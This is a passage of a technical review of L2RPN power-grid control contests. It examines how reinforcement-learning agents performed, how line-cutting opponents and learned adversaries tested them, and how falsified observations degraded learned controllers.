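Zhou and colleagues print adaptability scores exactly half as large, but the order is the same. Baidu's score of 59.26 in the robustness track does not mean that its agent was worse than KAIST's, which scored 75.72, because that track had an opponent that cut lines. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark that uses the same base grids, also warns that scores are hard to compare between contests because each had its own time series.

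The runner-up on the adaptability track, kunjietang, was an expert system without reinforcement learning. It simulated switching actions from an ordered list of 200 and finished 1.74 points behind Baidu. It was probably Huawei's entry, since Marot and colleagues report the same four companies in the same order on both tracks. A similar system, tlEEmCES, came fifth on the robustness track, about 18 points behind Baidu.

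Learning therefore seems to have added very little on the adaptability track and considerably more on the robustness track. The teams also differed in other ways, so the gaps between their scores don't reflect learning alone. Huawei's figures allow a cleaner comparison because the team built its agent in stages. The expert agent, which searched the shortened list, scored between 40 and 45. A network trained to imitate it scored 40. Reinforcement learning, starting from that network, brought the score close to 50, a gain of about ten points over imitation and five to ten over the expert agent.

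All the agents that used reinforcement learning also ran simulations before acting, and all the leading teams added hand-written rules, such as doing nothing while no line is near its limit. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) describes the winning solutions as expert rules and brute-force simulation, with reinforcement learning added for a final boost. So when one of these agents picks the right switch, the choice may come more from the simulator or a rule than from anything the agent learned.

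### Which substations the top three used

Marot and colleagues counted every substation reconfiguration that the top three agents carried out in the 24 test weeks of the robustness track:

| Agent | Reconfigurations | Substations used | Used by this agent alone | Longest sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 299 | 18 | 19, 22 | 6 |
| Huawei | 173 | 20 | 5, 11, 18, 20 | 5 |
| State Grid | 296 | 16 | none | 15 |

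Baidu's and State Grid's agents averaged about twelve reconfigurations per scenario and Huawei's about seven, although a full week has 2,016 steps. Van der Sar and colleagues report that Baidu's and State Grid's agents returned the grid to its reference topology once it was safe. These resets may explain part of the difference, and if the organisers counted them, many of the reconfigurations did not relieve an overload.

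All three agents often used substations 16, 23 and 28, which are hubs of the grid. Substations 4, 26 and 29 were important for only two of the three. In more than 70% of its sequences, each agent made a single reconfiguration and then did nothing, and for Huawei's agent the figure was above 80%. Baidu's agent stood out for sequences of two or three reconfigurations, which made up more than a fifth of its total. Only State Grid's agent produced long sequences, with up to 15 reconfigurations in a row at up to seven substations.

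The useful changes were spread over many more substations than on the 14-substation grid, where nearly all of them were at two. Each agent used about half of the larger grid's 36 substations, and good agents differed in which ones they used. But most interventions still consisted of one switch, after which the agent could leave the grid alone.

### Does an agent that uses a hub know that it is a weak point?

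The list of hubs shows where the agents acted, which can be some distance from the grid's weak points. In the three-substation grid, the operator cures the overload by splitting substation A, so A would come first in a count of the operator's actions. But the overloaded line runs between B and C, and the lines whose loss causes a blackout, A–C and B–C, meet at C, where the operator never acts.

An agent that had learned nothing and picked at random from the full list would also act mostly at hubs, because a few very large substations account for most of that list. A fair test would compare how often an agent acts at a hub with the hub's share of the agent's shortened list, but Marot and colleagues do not make this comparison.

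All three agents used the same hubs even though their teams trained them by different methods, which is better evidence that switching at these hubs has a large effect on this grid. But all three also checked their actions with the same simulator, so the agreement may come from the simulator's calculations rather than from anything the agents learned separately. A map of the grid also shows which substations are hubs, so identifying them doesn't require an agent.

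The counts cannot show whether the top agents had learned that a hub was a weak point. An agent that had learned this might be expected to take precautions, such as keeping spare capacity on the surrounding lines. The top agents had little opportunity to do so, because their rules kept them from acting while no line was close to its limit. Even an agent that knew the grid's weak points perfectly would have waited for trouble before acting.

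### A December morning

In one scenario on the robustness track, Baidu's agent performed at its best and, soon afterwards, at its worst. At 6 a.m. on 11 December, the opponent cut a very high-voltage line between substations 26 and 30, which was supplying much of the demand in one corner of the grid. The power moved to smaller lines into the same area, overloading some and leaving others with almost no spare capacity, while demand kept rising until 10 a.m.

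Baidu's agent was the only one that didn't lose the grid. It took 20 actions at seven substations in about four hours, dealing with new overloads as they appeared. Some of the actions were combined in sequences of three to five. Human operators find it hard to study combinations of more than three actions, so the organisers said some of these sequences could count as superhuman.

At each step, Baidu's agent takes the candidate action that gives the lowest loading right away, so it isn't clear how it could carry out a five-step plan. There may have been no plan, and each action may have left or caused an overload that triggered the next action. Marot and colleagues, however, believe that learning to plan sequences was one of the things that set Baidu's and Huawei's agents apart.

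Baidu's policy can plan ahead only through its choice of candidate actions, if it plans at all. Suppose one action gives the lowest loading now but leads to a blackout an hour later. The simulation covers only one step, so the agent would choose that action if it were on the list, and the policy can prevent the blackout only by leaving it off. Evolutionary training rewards long survival, so it would favour policies that do this. Such a policy would contain knowledge of harmful actions that a one-step simulation misses. An analyst could look for this knowledge by finding actions that give lower simulated loading than everything on the list, then running the grid forward to see whether they lead to failure. Zhou and colleagues' experiments show that the policy learned to propose good candidates, but not whether it also learned to exclude actions that reduce loading at first and cause failure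 later.

A little later, the opponent attacked again and Baidu's agent lost the grid. Marot and colleagues write that a human could most probably have dealt with this attack, and conclude that such an agent would be better as an operator's assistant than in sole charge of a network. What the agent had learned from practice did not carry over to a problem that the organisers considered easier. An agent with a general understanding of where the grid was weak should have been less likely to fail this way.

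### What the organisers learned from the failures

There were nine scenarios out of 24 on the robustness track that no agent completed, and seven on the adaptability track. Almost all of the nine were in winter, when demand is higher. Marot and colleagues examined the state of the grid when the agents failed these nine scenarios. Four looked difficult but possible with switching alone, three seemed to require redispatching as well, and two looked nearly impossible with the tools the contest allowed.

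On the adaptability track, all seven unfinished scenarios had a high share of renewable power, at 27% or 32%. Three started with so many overloads that they looked impossible to complete. In the other scenarios with a 32% share, it was hard to carry renewable power away from substation 61, and lines in the south were sometimes overloaded at the same time.

People learned this about where a grid fails by using trained agents, without looking inside them. When the grid fails under an agent that does nothing, the cause may be a problem that one switching action would have fixed. A strong agent fixes most of those problems, so the failures that remain are more likely to show the limits of the grid itself.

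But a strong agent can also fail because of its own mistakes, and it is difficult to tell these failures from those caused by a nearly impossible scenario. In their review of the unfinished scenarios, the organisers put the December scenario among the two that looked nearly impossible. In their closer study of it, however, they say that a human could probably have survived the attack that ended it.

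## The contest opponent that cuts lines, and what training against it taught

An L2RPN agent trained without an opponent gains little from learning which lines the grid cannot lose. Van der Sar and colleagues call this an N-0 setting, with no need to plan for the loss of a line, whereas real operators work to N-1. For the robustness track of the 2020 NeurIPS contest, RTE added an opponent program that cut lines without warning. That contest is more likely than most to have taught agents where a grid breaks.

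### The ideal opponent, and why RTE didn't build it

In *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020) argue that N-1 simulations of a large grid take too much computing to run continuously for the hours ahead. They wanted to train agents to withstand the loss of a line, so that the agents would not need these simulations while running the grid.

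They describe training as a game between the agent's policy π and the opponent's policy ψ. If R is the reward that the agent receives at each step, the best policies are

π\* = argmax E[ΣR | π, ψ\*] and ψ\* = argmin E[ΣR | π\*, ψ].

The agent picks a policy to maximize its reward and the opponent picks one to minimize that reward, each assuming the other plays as well as possible. An agent that can withstand the best possible opponent can therefore withstand any other.

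Grid2Op's documentation page *Opponent Modeling* describes a similar ideal, an "oracle opponent" that always finds the worst line to cut for a given agent. It might do this by simulating every cut before choosing one. But the harm depends on how the agent responds over the following hours, so the opponent would have to simulate each cut to the end of the episode with that agent in control. The developers judged such an opponent too hard to find and wrote simpler rules that approximate it.

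Omnes and colleagues also considered training an opponent, but it would have needed reliable and varied agents to practise against. RTE was running the contests to obtain such agents in the first place. A contest also needs an opponent that stays the same while the entrants improve. (Other researchers later trained attackers against the winning agents.)

### Ten lines and a weighted draw

An opponent without limits would win at once, for instance by cutting every line that feeds one load. RTE therefore let it cut at most one line in every 24 hours, and the agent could not reconnect that line for four hours. The opponent could choose from only ten of the grid's 59 lines. All ten also went out for planned maintenance, so entrants' agents already had to cope without them. The organisers did not choose them for the damage their loss would do.

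The opponent chose a random time within each 24-hour period. It then drew a line at random, with a probability proportional to the line's current loading divided by its average loading:

P(*i*) = (ρᵢ / average ρᵢ) ÷ the sum of the same ratio over all the lines it can cut.

Suppose there were only three such lines, with loadings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and average loadings of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The ratios of loading to average are 1.5, 1 and 1, so the opponent would pick the lines with probabilities of about 43%, 29% and 29%. If it used the loadings alone, the probabilities would be 50%, 33% and 17%, and it would cut the lightly loaded line less often.

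The division by the average is a compromise between two aims. Omnes and colleagues wanted the cuts to be as harmful as possible, so that agents would have to prepare for serious trouble. This favours cutting heavily loaded lines, because losing one usually pushes more current onto its neighbours. But they also wanted to spread the cuts evenly, because this is more realistic and because entrants could otherwise predict which line would go next. Their formula for the ideal contest opponent therefore includes a penalty proportional to the largest difference in the number of cuts between any two lines. In the settings for the 2020 contest, the ten average loadings run from 0.2 to 0.6. Without the division, the opponent would have cut the line with the highest average about three times as often as the line with the lowest.

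A line's loading is only a rough guide to how much damage cutting it will do. In the three-substation grid, B–C is the most heavily loaded line, but cutting it leaves two steps before A–C trips, while cutting A–C trips B–C immediately. An opponent that targeted the most heavily loaded line would therefore choose the less damaging of the two cuts.

The contest opponent was weak by design. Grid2Op lets an opponent see what the agent has just done and look one step ahead, but this one did neither. Its source code, which Grid2Op publishes, chooses where to strike using only a hand-entered list of ten lines and ten averages, plus each line's loading and whether it is connected. It skips any line that is already out, but nothing prevents it from cutting one line while another is under maintenance.

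An agent could also learn the opponent's pattern of attacks instead of the grid's weak points. In 2020 there was exactly one cut per day, so once a cut had ended, an agent could in principle have stopped guarding against another until the next day. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) explains how RTE changed this for the 2021 contest. The new opponent cut a line about once a day on average, but at irregular intervals and for two to eight hours. It cut its most frequent target at most four times as often as its least frequent one. The ten lines stayed the same, so agents could still learn which lines might be cut.

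### The cross-test

To find out whether practice with the opponent made agents more robust, Omnes and colleagues took three of the best agents from the NeurIPS robustness track and one strong agent from the earlier WCCI contest, which had no opponent. They ran all four under both contests' conditions on the same 36-substation grid, along with two simple baselines:

| Agent | Contest it came from | Score without opponent | Score with opponent | Points lost |
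|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | NeurIPS | 71.21 | 61.05 | 10.16 |
| Huawei | NeurIPS | 63.97 | 52.42 | 11.55 |
| State Grid | NeurIPS | 73.73 | 45.00 | 28.73 |
| zenghsh3 | WCCI | 58.21 | 19.10 | 39.11 |
| Reconnects lines, otherwise does nothing | baseline | 25.75 | 10.76 | 14.99 |
| Does nothing | baseline | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Baidu's NeurIPS agent kept 86% of its score when the opponent was present, while the WCCI agent kept only a third. The baseline that just reconnects lines kept about 42%. The WCCI agent ran an intact grid well but performed poorly after losing a line.

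Baidu's agent scored 59.26 on the contest leaderboard and 61.05 when Omnes and colleagues reran the agents for their own comparison. The second score is a separate result, not a correction, and the other two NeurIPS agents also scored slightly higher in the rerun. Marot and colleagues print both sets of figures in their retrospective, the first as contest results and the second as a comparison of agents.

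Omnes and colleagues warn that they cannot draw a firm conclusion from a single strong WCCI agent. They did not test KAIST's agent, which won the WCCI contest. The WCCI agent that Omnes and colleagues tested also came from Baidu, according to Marot and colleagues, so the comparison is partly between an earlier and a later Baidu agent. Between the two, Baidu adopted evolutionary training, and the rules began to allow redispatching, which four of the five best teams on the robustness track used.

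General improvement, however, should raise an agent's score with or without the opponent. Baidu's newer agent was 13 points ahead of its older one without the opponent and 42 points ahead with it. Most of the 42-point lead therefore comes from coping better with line cuts, although redispatching may have contributed as much as training against the opponent did.

State Grid's result also shows that practice with the opponent does not guarantee robustness. Its agent had the best score without the opponent, which Omnes and colleagues attribute to lower energy losses, but its score fell by nearly 29 points when the opponent cut lines.

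### The same agent trained both ways

A better test is to train the same agent with and without an opponent. Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025), in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, did this on a grid with only five substations. They trained three designs, which differed in how the agent received information about the grid, five times each with an opponent and five times each without. None of the agents used the simulate function.

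The researchers recorded how many training steps an agent needed before it could complete a given week and not fail it in later checks. With one design, which represents the grid as a graph of substations, agents typically needed about 780,000 steps when they trained without an opponent and about 120,000 when they trained with one. The result was the same for two weeks that the researchers had kept out of training.

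A second design, which represents each piece of equipment separately, seems to have gained even more, going from an average of 1.6 million steps to about 110,000 in most weeks. But the spread around the 1.6 million is so wide that one of the five runs probably never became stable. Runs that never stabilized were counted as six million steps, and without that run the average would be about half a million.

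The researchers made these checks without the opponent, so agents that had practised with line cuts also learned ordinary operation faster. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues point out that a fixed set of scenarios gives an agent little variety, and that an opponent adds some. An agent that loses lines in training encounters flows and heavy loadings that it would otherwise rarely see. Learning_RL's 2019 curriculum had a similar effect by letting the agent continue through overloads. An opponent can therefore improve an agent just by widening its experience, so a better score after such training doesn't prove that the agent has learned which lines are critical.

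### Measuring whether an agent was ready

A contest score mixes two skills, because an agent can survive a cut either by being ready for it or by dealing with the consequences. Omnes and colleagues measured readiness alone with what they call the N-1 reward. At every step, they simulated cutting each of the ten lines separately from the grid as the agent had left it. A cut scored 1 if it left no line overloaded and 0 otherwise.

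There are two obvious ways to combine the ten results. Adding them up treats all lines equally, so a grid with one fatal weakness still gets 90% of the full score. Taking only the worst result gives that grid zero, but it also gives zero to a grid with ten weaknesses. Omnes and colleagues chose something in between. They ranked the results from worst to best and gave the result in place *j* the weight

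w(*j*) = exp(−λ(*j* − 1)/(*n* − 1)),

where *n* is the number of lines and λ determines how quickly the weights shrink. They set λ so that the worst 20% of the lines, or two out of ten, carried 95% of the total weight.

The effect of this choice takes a few lines to work out. With ten lines, each weight is the previous one multiplied by q = exp(−λ/9), so the two largest weights make up (1 − q²)/(1 − q¹⁰) of the total. For this to equal 0.95, q has to be about 0.22, which makes λ about 13.5. The weights are then roughly 1, 0.22, 0.05, 0.01 and so on. A dangerous line scores zero and moves to the front of the ranking, where the weight is largest. With *k* dangerous lines, the share of the full score that remains is therefore about qᵏ:

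| Dangerous lines out of ten | Equal weights | Omnes and colleagues' weights | Worst line only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 90% | 22% | 0 |
| 2 | 80% | 5% | 0 |
| 3 | 70% | 1% | 0 |

The steep drop suits the N-1 rule, which a grid breaks if any single cut would overload it. But the measure hardly distinguishes between three dangerous lines and eight. Making five of the eight safe would be very useful preparation, though it would raise an agent's score by only about one percentage point. A slight overload that an agent could fix in one move also counts the same as one that would trip a line immediately.

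### Who had prepared

Omnes and colleagues ran the agents through the 24 test weeks of the robustness track with the opponent turned off and simulated each of the ten cuts at every step. An agent that survives all the weeks faces nearly half a million simulated cuts. Every agent's readiness fell as demand rose, since busier lines have less room for extra current. In several high-demand weeks, no agent stayed ready for long.

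Baidu's agent scored clearly higher than the others at all times of the week and in almost all 24 weeks. Huawei's and State Grid's agents did about as well as the baseline that only reconnects lines, which Omnes and colleagues found disappointing given the agents' high contest scores. The WCCI agent scored slightly lower than all the others. Some of these differences may be small because of the weights, since an agent that reduced the number of dangerous lines from six to three would score almost the same as one that did nothing.

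Results for individual lines do not have this problem. For each of the ten lines, Omnes and colleagues calculated how often its loss would have caused an overload under Baidu's agent and under the reconnecting baseline. The probability was lower with Baidu's agent for all ten. They conclude that the agent was robust across the whole grid, and they believe that the opponent's evenly spread cuts helped make it so.

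It's harder to say what Baidu's agent had learned. When it acts, it picks the candidate that gives the lowest loading on the busiest line, and a grid with more spare capacity can more easily absorb the loss of almost any line. An agent could therefore become better prepared for all ten cuts through one general habit, without learning which lines are critical. The improvement on every line fits this explanation as well as it fits detailed knowledge of ten weak points. An agent that accepted a higher loading somewhere to protect the grid against one especially dangerous cut would be better evidence of such knowledge, but Omnes and colleagues did not look for such cases. They also did not test the other 49 lines, which the opponent never cut. If the agent had learned about the grid in general, it should have been better prepared to lose those lines too.

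### Preparing for a cut and repairing after it

Operators take preventive actions before a fault, so that the grid can withstand it, and corrective actions afterwards. The N-1 reward counts only prevention, because it is calculated before the agent can respond. Grid2Op's documentation also defines a looser N-1 rule that allows for correction. Under this rule, a grid is N-1 secure with corrective action if, after any cut, some quick action would bring it back within its limits.

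Most of the leading agents seem to have relied on correcting problems as they arose. Huawei's agent was barely better prepared for a line cut than the reconnecting baseline, yet it scored 52.42 against the opponent, while the baseline scored 10.76. The difference must come largely from what the agent did once lines were overloaded or nearly so. Omnes and colleagues also suspect that the high scorers depended on correction, but they left measuring that skill to later work.

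An agent that repairs the grid after a cut can see which lines are overloaded, so it doesn't have to know in advance which line is critical. It usually has two steps to find a switching action that relieves the overloads, and it can check candidates with the simulate function. Baidu's agent was repairing in this way on the December morning when it kept the grid running with 20 actions. Like the agents on the 14-substation grid, such an agent has learned remedies, but it needs them for more kinds of trouble.

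An agent can't repair the grid after a cut if it has no time to act. If the cut pushes another line past the second, higher threshold, that line trips immediately. A cut can also end the game immediately. On the 14-substation grid, the agents' most common change at substation 8 left a load dependent on a single line, and no switching can restore its supply once that line is cut. The agent would have to avoid the change or undo it before the cut. To do either, it must take into account a failure that hasn't happened yet, which is much closer than repair to knowing where the grid is weak.

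A repair can also work only temporarily. One example from Grid2Op is a battery that relieves an overload by discharging. The grid is secure at each step while the battery has charge, but the battery may be empty before the line comes back. An agent that relies on this repair has to account for how long the line will be out and save enough charge beforehand. The 2020 agents had no batteries, but they faced a similar problem when a line was out for four hours while demand kept rising.

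The contest gave agents little reason to prepare for attacks. The opponent disconnected one of its ten target lines for at most four hours a day, topology changes cost almost nothing, and the score didn't measure readiness. The leading teams also had their agents wait to act until a line was heavily loaded, which further discouraged preparation.

Some later entrants deliberately prepared for line cuts, doing much of the work before training began. As van der Sar and colleagues report, the winner of the 2023 TU Delft contest built its agent's list of actions with three search programs modelled on Huawei's Teacher. One looked for the best action when a line was overloaded, another for the best response to a cut, and the third for actions that would soften the effect of a cut that might still come. To judge these precautions, the third program had to work out what the cut would do to the grid,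 so it also produced information about which cuts were dangerous. The agent received the resulting list of precautions, but not the information about which cut each one was for.

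## A second agent trained to make the winners fail

The 2020 contest opponent followed a fixed rule, so it could not learn which of its cuts did the most harm. In 2021, a group of researchers replaced it with an agent trained by reinforcement learning to make the winners of the 2020 contests fail. Unlike any controller in those contests, this agent had a reward that depended directly on finding where a grid breaks.

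### An agent rewarded for blackouts

The adversary moves first. It observes the grid and may cut a line, the simulator calculates the new flows, and then the controller responds. The adversary's reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed, so it gains whatever the controller loses. Unlike in Omnes and colleagues' ideal game, the controller's policy π stays fixed while the adversary trains, and the adversary looks for the policy

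ψ\* = argmin E[ΣR | π, ψ],

where R is the controller's reward. The adversary therefore learns to beat one particular controller, and it may learn as much about that controller's mistakes as about the grid.

The researchers let the adversary cut a line only once every 50 steps, or about every four hours. It could choose from about a sixth of the lines, or roughly ten on the 36-substation grid. They had found that losing certain lines blacks out the grid immediately, so they excluded those lines. An episode lasted at most 864 steps, or three days.

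They compared the adversary with two attackers that had learned nothing. One cut lines entirely at random. The other also chose at random but favoured lines with a large flow, much as the contest opponent did. These are the average numbers of steps that the controllers survived:

| Attacker | KAIST's agent, 14 substations | KAIST's agent, 36 substations | Baidu's agent, 36 substations |
|---|---|---|---|
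| None | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| Random cuts | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| Random cuts, weighted by flow | 322 | 44 | 155 |
| Learned adversary | 160 | 35 | 7 |

Baidu's agent, which won both tracks of the NeurIPS contest, lost the grid after about 35 minutes. But much of the damage in the table required no learning. On the larger grid, the learned adversary shortened the KAIST agent's survival by 703 steps, only 20 more than random cuts and nine more than weighted ones. KAIST had built its agent for a contest without an opponent, and almost any cut soon brought it down, so the attacker had little to learn.

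The choice of line mattered much more against Baidu's agent, which had practised against the contest opponent. Under random cuts it again lost most of its steps, but it still lasted almost nine hours, long enough for two or three cuts, while the learned adversary usually needed only one to make it fail. Baidu's agent also survived longer when the random cuts favoured lines with a large flow, as those cuts were more like the ones it had met in training. It may have been less prepared for other cuts, and the adversary may have found one of those.

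On the 14-substation grid, random cuts shortened survival time considerably, and the learned adversary more than halved what remained. The KAIST agent scored 19 under random cuts and −15 under the learned adversary, on a scale where 0 is the score for doing nothing on an unattacked grid.

The absolute numbers are weak evidence of how these agents would cope with ordinary faults. The attackers in this experiment could make nearly six cuts a day, compared with one for the contest opponent, which probably explains part of the damage from random cuts.

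### Moving the adversary to other agents

An adversary that had learned only one controller's mistakes should do badly against another. To test this, the researchers trained an adversary against each of three controllers on the 36-substation grid and then let every adversary attack all three. The controllers were KAIST's agent, the Nanyang agent that came third in the WCCI contest, and a basic action-value agent from a public collection. The table gives the steps survived:

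| Adversary trained against | Attacking KAIST's agent | Attacking Nanyang's agent | Attacking the basic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 790 | 451 | 128 |
| KAIST's agent | 18 | 98 | 27 |
| Nanyang's agent | 118 | 186 | 27 |
| The basic agent | 444 | 409 | 25 |

The adversary trained against KAIST's agent also made the other two agents fail. It made Nanyang's agent fail sooner than the adversary trained against that agent did. The researchers conclude that it had learned some concept of critical lines rather than merely exploiting flaws in one controller. They also warn grid operators that keeping a controller's code secret is not a sufficient defence, because an attacker can practise on a different controller.

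The adversary trained against the basic agent transferred poorly to other agents. Nanyang's agent lasted almost as long against it as with no attacks. KAIST's agent lasted 444 steps, compared with only 55 under random line cuts in the earlier comparison, so this adversary did much less harm than random cuts. The adversary probably learned little because the basic agent failed so easily. The basic agent lost the grid within 128 steps without attacks, and within about 25 whichever adversary attacked it. An adversary trained against such a weak agent can earn nearly the full reward by cutting almost any line, even one whose loss would hardly affect a competent controller.

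KAIST's agent also scored lower than Nanyang's under two of the three adversaries, although it scored far higher without attacks. The researchers suggest that Nanyang's agent was more robust because it consists of two agents and picks an action from one or the other depending on the state.

### A concept of critical lines?

The transfer results are weaker evidence for such a concept than they look, because the comparison does not include random cuts. Nanyang's agent lasted 98 steps against the adversary trained on KAIST's agent. Random cuts brought down KAIST's agent almost as fast as its adversary did. If the same is true of Nanyang's agent, the transfer result reflects that agent's fragility rather than anything the adversary learned. The researchers also did not test any of the three adversaries on Baidu's agent, for which the choice of line to cut mattered most.

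Whether a line is critical depends on the state of the grid, so an attacker with a concept of critical lines should change its target as demand changes. But an attacker that always cut the same line could transfer just as well, provided the line was a bad one to lose. This could happen in the three-substation grid from the beginning, if demand at C varies while the two generators keep their shares of production. If A–C is cut, all the power for C has to flow through B–C, which has a limit of 70 MW. If B–C is cut, it all has to flow through A–C, which has a limit of 130 MW. At a demand of 60 MW, either line can supply C alone. At 100 MW only A–C can, and at 180 MW neither can. An attacker that cut A–C every time would do the most damage at every level of demand, even if it had learned only that A–C is the worse line to lose.

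To separate these possibilities, the researchers could have compared their adversary with an attacker that always cuts the line the adversary cut most often. They could also have checked whether the adversary changed targets between night and evening.

There is some evidence that the adversary found weaknesses in the grid itself. In an example from the 14-substation grid, cutting the line it chose pushes three other lines above their limits, while a random cut typically overloads none. These overloads follow from the physics, before the controller can respond. But the controller had already chosen the grid's topology, so its earlier decisions may have contributed to the overloads.

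### What simulating every cut would have shown

The experiment doesn't include an attacker that simply calculates which cut is worst. Such an attacker could simulate cutting each of the ten lines, using ten power-flow calculations in total, and pick the cut that causes the worst overload. Omnes and colleagues avoided continuous N-1 simulation because of the computing time, but that is hardly an obstacle for an attacker that chooses a line only once every 50 steps.

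If such an attacker had also brought down Baidu's agent in about seven steps, anyone with a grid simulator could replace the learned adversary with ten calculations. If the calculating attacker had needed several cuts, the adversary would have learned something that a single snapshot doesn't contain, such as how an overload develops or which repairs the controller tends to get wrong.

An attacker could go further and simulate a few steps after each possible cut, with the controller running the grid. For ten lines and seven steps, that takes 70 simulated steps. The first cut was usually enough to make Baidu's agent fail, so this search might well have matched the learned adversary against it. Learning should help more when the search is larger, for instance when the attacker plans a sequence of cuts and the controller responds to each one.

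Before training the adversary, the researchers checked directly for lines whose loss causes an immediate blackout. The most damaging single failures on these grids were therefore already known, and the adversary could learn only about the rest.

### What the controller contributed

KAIST's and Baidu's agents defended the grid while the adversary learned which of its cuts made them fail. The adversary saw the state of the grid and received a reward, and everything it learned about harmful cuts was held in its own neural network. Nobody examined a controller's weights to find the attacks.

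The experiment therefore supports only the modest claim that a good controller can help somebody else find the grid's weak points. A weak controller loses the grid after almost any cut, while a better one recovers from the easy cases, so an adversary trained against it earns a large reward only for the hard ones. Consistent with this, the adversaries trained against better controllers transferred better, but there were only three controllers, and they differed in more than quality. The experiment doesn't show that the controllers themselves had learned where the grid was weak. Baidu's agent is, if anything, evidence against that, since it had trained for the loss of lines and still lost the grid after a single cut.

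An attacker can also learn without a trained controller. In *Q-Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Smart Grid Against Sequential Topology Attacks*, Yan, He and colleagues trained an attacker on a simulator of cascading failures, using three standard test systems. It learned action values for sequences of line outages and tried to cause a system failure with as few attacks as possible. Measuring how much a good controller adds to an attacker's training would require training one attacker with the controller and another without it, then testing both against the same defended grid. The 2021 experiment did not include this comparison.

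### Retraining the controller

The researchers then used the adversary to improve the defence. They trained KAIST's agent first without attacks and afterwards with them, in three versions, each facing a different attacker. These are the steps that each version survived:

| Version of KAIST's agent | No attack | Random cuts | Weighted random cuts | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without attacks | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
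| Trained against random cuts | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Trained against weighted random cuts | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Trained against the learned adversary | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the learned adversary raised survival under its attacks from 46 steps to 333, or from about four hours to more than a day. Training against random cuts helped a little against random cuts but not at all against the adversary. All three retrained versions had practised with line cuts, so the improvement depended on which cuts the agent practised on.

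In one example, the researchers cut the same line once with the original agent running the grid and once with the retrained one. With the original agent, another line overloaded one step later, the overloads spread to several more lines within six steps, and a blackout soon followed. The retrained agent distributed the load better from the first step and kept the grid running.

The retrained agent also did better when nobody attacked it. It completed all ten test episodes, while every other version failed at least one, and its score rose from 41 to 56. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) reports a similar gain in another task, where agents trained on falsified measurements learned faster and earned more reward than agents trained on correct ones. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues' agents, by contrast, earned less reward during training when an opponent was active,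 but their rewards varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of more stable and robust policies.

The learned adversary did hardly more harm to the original KAIST agent than random cuts did, yet training against it improved the agent far more. Perhaps its attacks were harder to handle, but the original agent was too fragile for survival times to show the difference. Or perhaps the adversary repeated a few attacks often enough for the agent to master each one. The researchers attribute the gain to more difficult practice, which fits either explanation.

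The retrained agent was still unsafe, losing the grid on average before the middle of the episode. It lasted about as long against the adversary as against random cuts, which suggests that the adversary's choices had lost much of their advantage over random ones. A new adversary trained against the improved agent might find other weaknesses, but the researchers left alternating between training the two agents to later work.

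### Deceiving the agent instead of cutting a line

Another group of experiments leaves the grid intact and falsifies what the agent observes. The agent then chooses an action that would suit the false state, and the simulator applies it to the real one.

*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) tested this on an action-value agent for the L2RPN task. Small random errors in the agent's data reduced its average survival from about 18 steps (an hour and a half of simulated time) to 14, while small errors chosen to change its decisions reduced it to 5 and cut its reward by more than 75%. The agent was weak even without these errors, and the results varied enormously between tests.

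Chen and colleagues explain that the agent was sensitive because it assigned nearly equal values to its best actions, so a slight change in the data could put a different action on top. For the same reason, at least the top of a ranking of good and bad actions taken from a trained agent can depend on very small differences.

Falsified data mostly expose errors in the agent, and Chen and colleagues' experiments on voltage control show this more clearly than the L2RPN test. On a 39-substation grid, they compared learned controllers with one that calculates its actions from a simplified model of the grid. With correct data, the calculating controller and one of the learned ones had almost the same average reward, −1.41 and −1.42. With falsified data, the calculating controller fell to −2.44 and the learned one to −8.21. Both controllers ran on the same grid, so most of the damage came from how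 the learned one responded to false data. An attacker could therefore learn how to mislead it without learning which lines the grid most needs to keep.

Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Topology Optimization*, also found that small changes in the data can drastically change a topology agent's decisions. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, compared several ways of falsifying an agent's data on the 14-substation grid. The agent mostly kept more than 90% of its reward and survival time under random errors and under errors calculated from its own network, but less than 30% under an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. A trained attacker had also done much better than chance against Baidu's agent, but this one had learned to deceive a controller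 with false data.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2021 experiment with a learned adversary that cuts lines in Grid2Op. Tjhay and colleagues come closest, but they confirm only that a trained attacker can do much more damage than a random one. *ROAM* (2026) trains attacker and defender in alternation, a step the 2021 researchers left open, but on a different task, in which the defender keeps changing the grid's settings so that an attacker's information goes out of date.

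Most recent tests of topology agents still use opponents with fixed rules. Van der Sar and colleagues found in their experiments that agents struggle against such an opponent, which is consistent with the damage random cuts did in 2021. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) uses the 118-substation grid with an opponent that can cut up to three lines, at most one in each area.

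An agent can do well against a fixed rule by exploiting it. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, did this openly in the 2026 contest of AI4RealNet, a successor to L2RPN that uses the 118-substation grid. The opponent there can attack 22 lines in three regions, but it calls off an attack if any line it can target in that region is already disconnected. The team's controller therefore keeps one such line disconnected in each region whenever loadings allow. In 764 test scenarios, the controller faced 62 attacks with this tactic and 2,378 without it. The tactic raised the number of completed scenarios only from 679 to 706.

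The same rule hurt one of the simplest baselines, an agent that only reconnected lines. In 2020, this agent did better than one that did nothing. Here it completed 92 scenarios while the do-nothing agent completed 152, because every reconnection made a region open to attack again.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues warn that their controller gives up spare paths, which an attacker free to choose another line could exploit. They propose replacing the fixed rule with adversaries that adapt their timing and targets. Testing the controller against such adversaries would be much closer to repeating the 2021 experiment.

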